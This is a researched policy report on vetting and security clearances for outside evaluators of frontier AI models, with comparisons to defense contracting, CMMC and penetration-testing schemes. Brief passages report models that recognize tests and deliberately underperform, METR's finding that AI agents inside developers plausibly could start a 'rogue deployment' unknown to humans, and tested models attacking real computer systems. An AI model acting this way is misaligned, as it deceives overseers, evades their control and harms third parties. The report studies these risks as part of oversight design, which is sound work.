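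When a request is classified, an outsider with a better idea might never learn that the government has the problem, and so could not start a company to solve it. The officials making the purchase might never learn that the outsider exists. Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to ask why an agency keeps buying from the same supplier.

### Other reasons companies stay away

An industry survey that Schwartz cited suggests that clearances are a common problem for companies and that general bureaucracy may be a bigger one. In the survey, 32 percent of small businesses called delays in getting clearances or access to classified facilities a significant challenge. Asked what they found most difficult about government processes, 56 percent of companies named the acquisition process and its paperwork, and 33 percent named regulation. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the two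 questions differed and the first figure covers only small businesses.

Accounting rules are the traditional explanation. The government can require contractors to disclose their costs and can audit what they report, with possible criminal penalties. At the 2011 hearing, Trey Hodgkins of the trade association TechAmerica said that such disclosures and the risk of losing intellectual property deterred commercial companies. Many technology companies could sell to other customers instead, since by his account government business made up 5 percent or less of their global market.

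In *The real barriers to entry in the federal marketplace* (Federal Computer Week, 2019), Kelman doubts that cost disclosure and social requirements, such as affirmative action plans, keep companies away from federal work. He had believed this when he ran federal procurement policy in the 1990s. He later helped test the idea by surveying 14 small technology companies that were new to federal work. Five named rigid requirements and poor access to users as the most important barrier, and four named the difficulty of writing proposals. Only one chose social requirements, and none chose cost disclosure.

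Kelman's survey is tiny, and its list of barriers did not include clearances, so it cannot show whether clearances matter. The answer also depends on which companies one asks. His respondents wanted to build government software, and many such projects involve no secrets. A company that makes spy satellites would probably have answered differently.

Clearance requirements are easy to confuse with the separate cybersecurity standards that defense contractors must meet to handle certain sensitive but unclassified information. Schwartz described a company with an annual budget of $3 million that spent $100,000 on certification last year and is spending another $100,000 on the audit this year. That is more than the average facility security officer's salary, and the company would have to pay it even if it never handled a classified document.

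Bresler and Bresler put much of the blame on the programs that are supposed to help small businesses. The government aims to give small companies 23 percent of eligible spending, and officials can reach that target with a few large awards. The military has also combined many purchases of aircraft parts into contracts that only big companies can handle. Both authors work for a small defense contractor, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the growth in $100 million "small" businesses fits their argument.

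Bradford Smith, whose mid-sized company had about 250 employees, told the 2011 hearing that it was too big for most contracts reserved for small businesses and had to compete with the largest companies for the rest. He said that many owners in his position had sold to larger companies. Such sales can also concentrate the market, even without clearance requirements.

### The companies that got in

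SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril entered the defense market despite the clearance rules. The best-known obstacles for SpaceX and Palantir had more to do with how the government buys things than with clearances. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force for ordering a large batch of rockets from a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin without competition. It dropped the case the next year after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition. Palantir, which makes data analysis software, sued the Army in 2016 for failing to consider commercial products for an intelligence system, and won. Its case relied on a 1994 law that requires agencies to prefer commercial products where possible.

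Anduril avoided part of the problem by paying for its own research and selling finished products, so it could start designing without waiting for a government contract.

These successes show that clearances do not close the market to newcomers. But all three companies had wealthy founders or investors who could pay for lawyers, security staff and years of development. A ten-person company with one promising product might face the same rules and give up, leaving little trace in the contract records.

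### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence that clearance requirements reduced competition is strongest where an agency excludes companies outright, as the Air Force did in its 2021 surveillance tender. But some of those companies might never have bid, or might have had no realistic chance of winning.

There is reasonable evidence that the process also discourages companies that could eventually qualify. The interviews and the industry survey both support this, and the costs and delays are large enough to make the complaints believable. But people who complain about a rule may overstate its importance, and neither source shows how many companies would have entered the market without the requirements.

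Clearance requirements are only weakly linked to concentration in the defense market as a whole. Other factors better explain the mergers, and most suppliers have no clearance. There is also no good evidence that clearance requirements raise prices. They might raise the price of a specialized service with only two or three cleared suppliers, but Carril and Duggan's results give no reason to assume this.

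A better study would compare similar contracts with and without a clearance requirement and count the bidders for each. It would have to account for the rarer skills that secret projects often need, which would limit the number of bidders anyway. Researchers could also use DCSA's records to compare companies whose sponsorship packages narrowly passed with those whose packages narrowly failed, and see which were still bidding for defense work a few years later.

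## What happened where private security assessors needed government accreditation?

The largest US scheme of this kind, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), attracted a growing number of private assessors, but far fewer than the government's timetable required. In July 2026 the Defense Department suspended the rule that would have made contractors use them. CMMC assessors resemble AI evaluators more closely than missile makers do, because they examine other companies for a living and need government approval to do so.

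### What a CMMC assessor must prove

Since 2016 the Defense Department has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors met them inconsistently, and the next year the department created the CMMC program to make contractors prove that they complied. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year, and government inspectors check those with the most critical information. Most of the controversy concerns the middle level, Level 2, where contractors that handle defense-related information were to hire a private firm to assess them every three years.

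An assessor firm does not need a sponsor, unlike a company seeking a facility clearance. It must first pass a Level 2 assessment of its own computer systems by the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, a team of government inspectors. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit with a no-cost government contract, then authorizes the firm. The program's rule, 32 CFR Part 170, also requires firms to disclose foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the form used for facility clearances. The department can refuse a firm over concerns about its owners.

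Individual assessors need training and certification. To lead a team, an assessor needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. Each team member must also pass a Tier 3 background investigation by DCSA. This is the kind used for a Secret clearance, although the assessor does not receive a clearance.

The Cyber AB (2026) wants the department to replace the DCSA investigation, which takes several months and delays new assessors, with a commercial background check. It argues that contractors' own employees handle the same sensitive information every day without a DCSA investigation, and that assessors probably see none of it in most assessments. The Cyber AB has an interest in a larger pool of assessors. It also overlooks that someone who inspects dozens of contractors learns where each one's defenses are weak, which a foreign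 intelligence service would very much like to know.

The vetting has also had gaps. The Defense Department's internal watchdog examined how 11 assessor firms had won authorization and concluded that the department had not made the process work effectively (DoD OIG, 2025). Officials had made sure that the firms met 10 of the 12 entry requirements. One of the watchdog's nine recommendations was to check within 30 days that every firm's head of quality control held the required certification, and to suspend the authority of firms that could not show this. The federal oversight website lists eight of the nine as open.

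### How short of assessors was the program?

The supply of assessors grew quickly in the months before the suspension. The December figures below come from GAO and the August ones from The Cyber AB.

| | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized assessor firms | 92 | Over 110 |
| Certified assessors | 633 | Over 1,100 |
| Certified professionals, who support the assessors | 1,339 | Over 2,000 |

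About 80,000 contractors needed a Level 2 certificate, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, reported 896 final certificates in February 2026, and The Cyber AB counted about 2,000 certified contractors in August. At that pace, certifying the rest would take decades. But the pace was slow partly because many contractors put the work off, as they had no general deadline before November 2026.

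The 1,100 assessors probably could not have kept up once the program was running. If 80,000 contractors each needed an assessment every three years, that would be about 26,700 a year. The rules require at least three certified assessors for each assessment, so 1,100 people could form roughly 370 teams. Each team would have to complete about 73 assessments a year, or one every five days, which looks unrealistic for a review of 110 requirements. The Cyber AB has proposed cutting the minimum to two assessors, which would reduce each team's load to about 48 a year, still almost one a week.

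The shortage was therefore real, but officials described it misleadingly. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department compared more than 100,000 companies with "only around 100 assessors". The second number is evidently a count of firms, which had about ten certified assessors each. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, cites experts who say the program needs thousands of assessors instead of around 100. That target is very high if the experts also meant firms, but if they meant people, the program already had more than 1,000.

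GAO found that the department had no documented plan for the risk that private firms could not carry out enough assessments, though it did not try to measure the shortage. Officials told GAO that the risk was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the underlying problem and, if used often, could defeat the purpose of the program. The department's policy also said that waivers were inappropriate for work that only cleared contractors could do. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to identify and prepare for such risks.

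#### Prices and waits

The department officially estimates that an assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, puts the usual price at $30,000 to $50,000 and says contractors have historically paid consultants $40,000 to $70,000 to prepare the documents. PreVeil has a reason to stress the expense because it wants small companies to be allowed to assess themselves, but The Cyber AB agrees that the largest costs come from putting the security measures in place and maintaining them.

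More assessors would therefore reduce only part of what businesses pay. Officials justified the suspension with an estimate that the program's later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. If 80,000 contractors each paid $50,000 for an assessment every three years, the total would be about $1.3 billion a year, less than a fifth of that estimate.

Waiting times are harder to establish because neither GAO nor The Cyber AB gives an average for contractors. A short wait in early 2026 would not have been very informative, because most contractors had not yet tried to book an assessment.

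### The suspension

On July 13, 2026, the War Department (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, suspended the outside assessments that were due to become a general requirement on November 10. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the program had too few assessors to meet the deadline and was driving small businesses away. The department's page *About CMMC* says contracts may now require only self-assessments, although the 110 security requirements still apply and government inspectors will check some companies.

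CMMC was meant to replace self-assessment. In August, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. When the Cyber AB assessed itself, its staff were less rigorous than the outside assessors who came later. It points out that security employees may hesitate to report failings to their bosses.

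Contractors broadly welcomed the pause. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its review and that over half supported the pause. This is not surprising, since most of the affected companies would have had to pay for the assessments. By late October the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

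### Cloud services and penetration testers

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks cloud services before US agencies use them. The UK's CHECK scheme approves companies to carry out penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a system with its owner's permission. The scheme belongs to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The firm counts for both schemes are approximate.

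| | CMMC | FedRAMP | CHECK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main entry rule | The firm passes a government assessment of its own systems, and its staff pass background investigations | An accreditation body assesses the firm against an international inspection standard and FedRAMP's own rules | The firm has qualified team leaders, and its testers hold UK security clearances |
| Approved firms | Over 110 | About 40 | About 50 |
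| Who pays | The contractor under assessment | The cloud provider under assessment | The organization whose system is tested |
| Main check on quality | The Cyber AB oversees firms and hears appeals | The accreditation body reassesses firms, and officials review their reports | The NCSC reviews firms' reports |

FedRAMP needs fewer assessment firms than CMMC because it covers hundreds of cloud services, while CMMC covers tens of thousands of contractors. FedRAMP also has looser requirements for assessors' staff, who, according to The Cyber AB, need no DCSA investigation to assess services at the Low and Moderate levels, the lower two of three.

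In all three schemes, the organization being assessed pays the assessor, so an assessor who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. FedRAMP has a useful safeguard. The assessor writes a report, but a government official decides whether to accept the risk of using the service. Under CMMC, the assessor firm issues the certificate itself, so a weak assessment can go undetected unless someone complains or an auditor reviews it.

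CHECK is the closest of the three to a clearance requirement for AI evaluators, because its testers need security clearances. The requirement has not reduced the market to two or three suppliers. However, penetration testing is a large commercial industry with many customers outside government, so a firm can build a team before it applies and keep the team busy afterwards.

### RAND's comparison of security regimes

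In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, asked what governments trying to protect AI developers could learn from US security rules in other industries. They describe seven case studies, although their table lists eight: rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracting, defense contractors' cybersecurity, cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also reviewed existing research and, in early 2025, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

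They conclude that a successful regime needs capable leadership, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Where one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and security gaps are more common. They also advise regulators to match the burden to each company's risk and resources, and to consult the companies affected. CMMC fits this fairly well, because the security requirements had existed for years but the department had not arranged for enough people to verify compliance.

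For AI developers, Mitch and colleagues outline three possible regimes:

- **Government standards.** A new federal institute would set mandatory rules for high-risk developers, inspect them and try to break into their systems. The RAND team expects this to give the most security and impose the heaviest burden.
- **Approval for federal use.** Developers would have to meet security standards before selling to the government. This would leave out companies that didn't want federal business.
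- **Industry certification.** Developers would agree on common standards and could lose their certificates for breaking them. The standards might be weak, because developers could simply decline to join.

A fourth option relies on voluntary cooperation, including giving developers wider access to the government's staff vetting programs. The second and third options use private assessors, so they would need a workforce like CMMC's, though much smaller.

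The study is about protecting developers from theft and sabotage, and it does not test how vetting affects the number of assessors. It also warns that an AI regulator should not copy any of the regimes wholesale, because each was partly a product of political compromise.

### Why some shortages ease and others persist

A shortage of assessors should ease if new people can learn the job, enter the profession without waiting for one of a few officials, and expect enough work to recover the cost. CMMC did well on training. More than 50 approved providers taught a published standard, and the number of certified assessors grew by about three quarters in eight months.

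The number of firms grew by only about a fifth. In December 2025, 14 candidates were waiting for government inspectors and another 14 had passed but still needed The Cyber AB's authorization. By August the number of firms had risen by around 20, fewer than the 28 already in the queue. Some candidates had failed, so delay may not explain the whole gap. Still, when one small government team must inspect every new firm, the size of that team limits how fast the market can grow.

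Unpredictable demand may have done more damage. About 80 percent of the assessor firms are small businesses. They paid to secure their own systems and then waited through roughly three years of federal rulemaking. Unlike defense contractors, they can't recover any of that expense from the government. When Davies announced the suspension, her office had not yet told The Cyber AB. The shortage of assessors had given the department a reason to suspend the requirement, but suspending it discourages new firms from entering, which could make the shortage worse if the requirement returns. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, but that forecast assumed the original timetable.

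### Where the comparison with AI evaluation fails

CMMC assessors check contractors against 110 written requirements, which are divided into 320 points to check. AI evaluators often have to invent their tests, and a method that works on one model may fail on the next. A training course therefore can't produce AI evaluators as quickly as CMMC assessors. An accreditor would also find it harder to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and might instead judge them on things that are easier to check, such as the security of their offices.

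A CMMC certificate lasts three years, but a contractor that significantly changes its network must pay for a complete new assessment. The Cyber AB complains that this requirement discourages contractors from improving their systems. An approval process designed around a three-year cycle would also suit frontier developers badly, because they release new models every few months.

AI evaluators also have very few potential clients. This makes a shortage of evaluators less likely, since a handful of frontier developers could not keep 110 firms busy. But an evaluator that angers one frontier developer may lose a large part of its market, while a CMMC assessor that fails one contractor can find thousands of others. CMMC was also due to become a condition of winning contracts, whereas developers mostly choose whether to admit an evaluator. The bills proposed in 2026 to license private AI verifiers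 could change that.

The case for vetting may be stronger for AI evaluators than for CMMC assessors. An assessor doesn't usually need to read a contractor's drawings to confirm that they are locked away, but an evaluator who retrains a copy of a model has to work with its weights.

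## What must evaluators see, and would clearances keep it safe?

Evaluators can find many dangerous abilities just by questioning a model, but they need deeper access to be reasonably confident that they haven't missed any. Clearances would give some protection against evaluators' employees who set out to steal or leak what they see. They would do little against outside hackers and careless mistakes, which caused most of the security incidents evaluators have disclosed. Developers can remove much of the danger by keeping the model weights on their own servers.

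### From black-box tests to access levels

Outside testers of leading models once had little more than black-box access, meaning they could ask a model questions and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compared this to evaluating software without reading or changing its code. A model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so black-box tests can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. Black-box testers also cannot study the model separately from the filters that screen its inputs and outputs.

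Their example is a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box tester can only look for conversations in which it does so. A tester who can read the model's activations could train a simple program to guess from them whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the program did no better than chance, the model probably wouldn't be representing the user's politics internally, so it couldn't pander to them. That would be better evidence than many conversations without pandering, although the program might also fail because of poor design.

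Three of the people who wrote the paper worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more modestly that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and has advantages. The tester sees how the system would actually behave, can use the same method on any model and exposes the developer to less risk. The 2024 paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

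Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three levels of access for evaluators in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to work.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions and answers, including the model's written reasoning and versions without safeguards. Basic facts about its training and safeguards | Finding obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
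| AL2 (gray-box) | Also the probabilities behind each word of an answer, the right to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data, and a description of the developer's test methods | Measuring abilities more precisely and bringing out those that safety training hides |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also full access to activations and other internals, the developer's complete test reports and details of the training data | Looking for concealed behavior inside the model and checking the developer's safety claims against its records |

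They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significantly more capable models, and AL3 for models whose release depends on the evaluation. They think developers could offer AL2 today with existing safeguards.

The labels are not yet standard. Hurel and colleagues borrowed them but put the model's raw written reasoning at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include it in AL1. An evaluator whose contract grants AL1 access should therefore check exactly what that access covers.

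### The errors that shallow access causes

An evaluator with too little access can miss a dangerous ability that the model has (a false negative) or overestimate what the model can do (a false positive).

Refusals can cause false negatives. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. AL1 partly solves this by including a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. With AL2 access, the evaluator can also retrain the model on new examples to see whether a hidden ability comes back.

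An evaluator can also miss a dangerous capability through bad luck. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a dangerous one-word question 2 percent of the time. An evaluator who asks it 50 times has a 36 percent chance of never seeing that answer (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). She would have to ask about 150 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With AL2 access, she could read the 2 percent directly from the model's output probabilities. This works less well for long tasks such as breaking into a network, where the model takes hundreds of steps and no single probability gives its chance of success.

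AL3 should also help evaluators catch a model that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly, but the evidence for this comes from models that anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so their view that AL3 gives the most accurate results is reasonable but still needs testing.

False positives are more likely when evaluators lack time or context. An evaluator in a hurry may be unable to repeat a surprising test, and one who knows nothing about the developer's filters may report a danger that those filters would block. Charnock and colleagues allow at least 20 working days for AL1 and AL2, the period that the EU's code of practice gives as appropriate for most evaluations. But Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Irregular's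 *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical turnaround for its tests. More documents would not help much on that schedule, because evaluators would not have time to read them.

For some questions, information about the developer matters more than access to the model's internals. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and learned how the companies were using them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without humans knowing.

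### Which access is most dangerous?

Even AL1 can give an evaluator a more dangerous version of the model than the one on sale. OpenAI (2026) says that some outside hacking tests use versions with lowered safeguards so that testers can measure the model's underlying capabilities. A thief might want such a version more than the public one.

The most detailed attempt to rank these dangers is a report by Hurel and colleagues for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. The taskforce consulted 39 experts through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and through individual consultations. Google, which funded the work, has an interest as a developer in how much access outsiders get, but evaluators, government officials and independent researchers also took part. The report covers private evaluators of closed models, not government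 testers.

The experts rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps an attacker, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. Hurel and colleagues call these ratings, which are expert judgements informed by research and public reports, "merely indicative". Few of the incidents cited involve evaluators, because companies disclose little about such cases.

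The experts considered permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, with four high risk ratings, more than any other kind. Asking questions and seeing test results had the lowest overall risk, although asking questions received a high risk rating for helping people get past safeguards.

This seems to contradict Charnock and colleagues, who include retraining in AL2 and think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. But they may have a different situation in mind. An evaluator who could alter the model that customers use might do enormous harm, while one who retrains a temporary copy on the developer's servers can do much less, as long as the developer deletes the copy afterwards.

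The risks and high ratings in the table below come from Hurel and colleagues. The last three columns are a rough judgement of what would help.

| Risk | Access with a high rating | Vetting people | Securing premises | Technical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: someone gets a working copy | Reading the model's internals | Yes, against insiders | Yes, if the model is only available there | Yes |
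| Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough to build a similar model | Training data | Yes, against insiders | Partly | Partly |
| Model manipulation: someone alters the model | Changing the model's internals | Yes, against saboteurs | Partly | Yes |
| Safety bypass: someone gets past the safeguards | Asking questions, changing internals | Partly | Little | Partly |
| Accidental exposure | Reading internals, training data, test results | Little | Partly | Yes |
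| Credential compromise: someone steals a login | Computing infrastructure | Little | Yes, if logins only work there | Yes |
| Access persistence: access continues after it should have ended | Changing internals, connected tools, infrastructure | Little | Partly | Yes |

Vetting helps most when the danger is a disloyal person with legitimate access. Hurel and colleagues' recommendations follow a similar pattern. They include staff screening among the protections against model theft, and they propose vetting evaluators to prevent weaponization, the use of a model to cause real harm. They do not list vetting as a control for accidental exposure, stolen logins or access that lasts too long. Their table of controls has no entry for model manipulation, even though they rate permission to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access.

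They assign every technical control to the developer alone. Many of their other controls, such as security training and checks on who still has access, are joint responsibilities. Evaluators can therefore do a good deal to protect a model, but they depend on the developer to build secure access.

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers a model called LLaMA without restricting access to the underlying data, software and model. Someone then posted the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Better vetting might have stopped that person, but Meta could have avoided the leak by letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers.

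### Security incidents at evaluators

METR (2026) gives an unusually frank account of two incidents. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer, behind an AI-written app that was supposed to require a login, but a flaw silently switched the login off. An attacker found the computer, took a key that gave METR access to publicly available models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

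METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge amounts of computing and often produce odd error messages. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. The damage could have been much worse, but the researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential company information, so the attacker got neither.

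In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally made unpublished test data accessible through a public website. The database should have contained only data from less sensitive models, but it also held some from sensitive ones.

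METR shut down nearly all its public services after the tip. A few days later it put the faulty one back online without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher then found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had briefly probed that service, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the flaw or reached any private data.

This is METR's own account, and METR made minor wording changes after showing a draft to several AI companies. However, the account includes enough embarrassing detail to be fairly convincing, and an outside security firm checked the findings on the first incident.

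A personnel clearance would not have prevented either incident, because nobody at METR was disloyal. The rules that come with a facility clearance are more relevant. They confine classified information to authorized computers, and a similar rule would have kept METR's key off the researcher's personal machine. METR has since tightened its rules on personal equipment without needing a government clearance. It has also hired a security lead, expanded its monitoring and moved its public services onto separate systems.

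The case that best supports vetting happened at another company, Anthropic. In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They found the model with the help of information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access when the story came out.

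Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. If the forum member knowingly shared the access, vetting might have found a problem, though a standard background check could easily miss membership of a private forum. Limiting the login to the contractor's own computers would have made the access harder whether or not the employee was honest.

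Evaluators can also cause harm without losing secrets. In 2026, models that Irregular was testing attacked real computer systems. Irregular blames human error and unintended internet access. Giving the engineers security clearances would not have fixed the test setup.

### The case for clearances

These incidents may give a misleading picture of the threat, because organizations are more likely to notice a clumsy theft than a successful spy. A foreign intelligence service seeking frontier AI secrets could try to recruit someone at an evaluator. That person might provide more than an employee of a single developer could, since an evaluator may test unreleased models from several companies. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators could accidentally carry know-how from one developer to another.

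Clearances address recruitment directly. Investigators look for debts, foreign ties and past misconduct that could make someone vulnerable to pressure or bribery. They can also check government records that a private employer cannot see. The facility clearance process applies similar scrutiny to the company's owners.

Under continuous vetting, automated systems continually check clearance holders' records for signs of trouble, and officials follow up on the alerts. Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) reported that roughly four million clearance holders were enrolled. ExecutiveGov reported that about 948,000 contractor employees were enrolled in September 2026.

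The alerts turn up new information. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a recruitment site for cleared workers, calculates that the system produced about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per hundred people in the last quarter of 2025. An evaluator with ten typical employees could expect one such alert roughly every two years. Few organizations of that size could run such checks themselves.

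A clearance could also spare evaluators some repeated vetting. Each developer now decides for itself whether an evaluator's staff are trustworthy, whereas the government can recognize its earlier decision when a worker moves. This takes about two days within the War Department, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting.

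Finally, clearance holders can go to prison for leaking classified information. That threat should deter some people who would break a confidentiality agreement, particularly those who expect a developer to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit.

### Why vetting can fail

Some of the most damaging leaks have come from people who held clearances. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor when he copied a huge collection of National Security Agency documents in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a cleared member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents in an online chat group and received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024. His superiors had warned him about how he handled intelligence.

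Clearances may still be useful despite these cases. Only a tiny fraction of about four million clearance holders become known leakers, and nobody can count the spies whom the process rejected or discouraged. But a single employee of an evaluator with AL3 access to several frontier models could do great harm, so even a low failure rate might be too high. The government itself supplements clearances with a separate policy on insider threats, in place since 2012, that includes minimum standards for agencies' programs, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

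Continuous vetting has weaknesses too. It works best when trouble leaves a record, such as an arrest or an unpaid debt. In the quarter ending June 2026, alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) rates the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor", because delayed improvements limit what continuous vetting can do. Periodic reinvestigations ended that June, with a few exceptions, and contractors' staff now update a questionnaire every five years.

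A recent theft of hacking tools resembles the danger at an AI evaluator more closely than most leaks of government documents. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, which develops ways to break into phones and computers and is a subsidiary of the defense contractor L3Harris. He stole eight components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant meant the tools only for the US government and select allies.

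Williams looked trustworthy. He had worked for an Australian intelligence agency, and in 2024 he earned more than $775,000, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. The broker paid him in cryptocurrency, and he spent much of the money on vacations, cars and a house. An automated check of his finances might not have flagged that spending, given his salary.

Trenchant kept the tools on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams could copy them onto a portable device and had the authority to view all activity on the network. When the company learned of a leak, it had him oversee the investigation, and it later fired one of his subordinates. He went on selling tools while the FBI investigated. Requiring a second person to approve each copy, and putting someone else in charge of the company's investigation, might have helped more than another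 background check.

The case also weakens the argument about penalties. Williams received more than seven years in prison for stealing trade secrets, and his lawyer told the court that the tools were not classified. Model weights can be trade secrets too, so an evaluator who stole them could already face prison. A clearance would not make the weights classified or bring them under the laws that protect government secrets.

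Casper and colleagues point out that developers' own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. Employees also tend to have wider access for longer. If a developer lets uncleared staff work with its weights, requiring clearances only from its evaluators would leave most of the insider risk in place.

Vetting is even less useful against remote theft. A hacker who steals a cleared employee's login gets whatever that employee can reach, and the employee may know nothing about it.

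### What technical limits and on-site work can replace

An evaluator can study a model's internals without a copy of it by sending a program to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In one version, the developer gives her a mock model to practice on and then runs her finished tests on the real one. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers removes the easiest way to steal them, so there is less need to investigate everyone who works on the evaluation.

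However, the results can themselves reveal secrets. An evaluator who collects enough output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and some combinations of internal measurements could let her reconstruct its weights. Developers therefore need to be able to refuse particular requests. This also gives them an excuse to block tests that might embarrass them, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over refusals.

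A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. It could let an evaluator run secret tests on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Keeping the tests secret helps evaluators because a developer that sees the questions can train its model to pass them. However, Charnock and colleagues report that all parties must be online at the same time and that privacy tools of this kind need to become more efficient before they can reliably handle very large computations.

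Some work is easier to do in person. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* describes how METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by the company's AI agents. Some evaluators place staff at a developer for longer periods. On-site evaluators can examine material on the developer's computers without taking any files away, although the developer has to provide space and supervision.

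Nuclear inspection is a precedent for access to extremely sensitive sites that does not always depend on the host government's vetting. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, according to Casper and colleagues. Many of them could never get a clearance from a country they inspect, yet they enter its nuclear sites under agreed rules.

Credentials that expire automatically are inexpensive and would reduce two of the risks in the RUSI report, stolen logins and access that lasts too long. METR shortened the life of its own credentials after the 2026 incidents. But shorter-lived credentials might not have stopped the theft in March, because the attacker had set up continuing access to the researcher's computer and might have collected the next key. A spending limit would have capped the loss either way.

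None of these measures can make an evaluator forget what she has learned. METR's most sensitive category of information includes model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents, which an employee could describe in conversation. An evaluator's own findings can also be dangerous, especially a list of ways around a model's safeguards. Developers can limit how many people learn such things, but they still have to trust those people. Careful vetting makes the most sense for this small group, and a private check might be enough if the information isn't classified.

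Unlike other tests, classified tests require clearances by law. An enclave might one day let cleared officials test a model without showing its developer the questions, but the people who write those questions and judge the answers would still need clearances.

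## Who evaluates frontier models today, and who lets them in?

A small group of private organizations tests closed frontier models, and each needs the developer's permission. The developer chooses the evaluator, decides how much to show it and usually keeps some control over what it publishes. In September 2026 six US companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has since given METR's staff access close to that of its own employees, but Anthropic can still remove evidence from their reports.

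### The evaluators and who pays them

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began by measuring what agents could do on a computer, and now also studies whether agents might do things nobody intended and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop them. It has at least 26 technical staff.

Donors provide most of METR's money. They include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and people at the trading firm Jane Street. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute is also a donor, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help, which accounts for a small part of METR's income.

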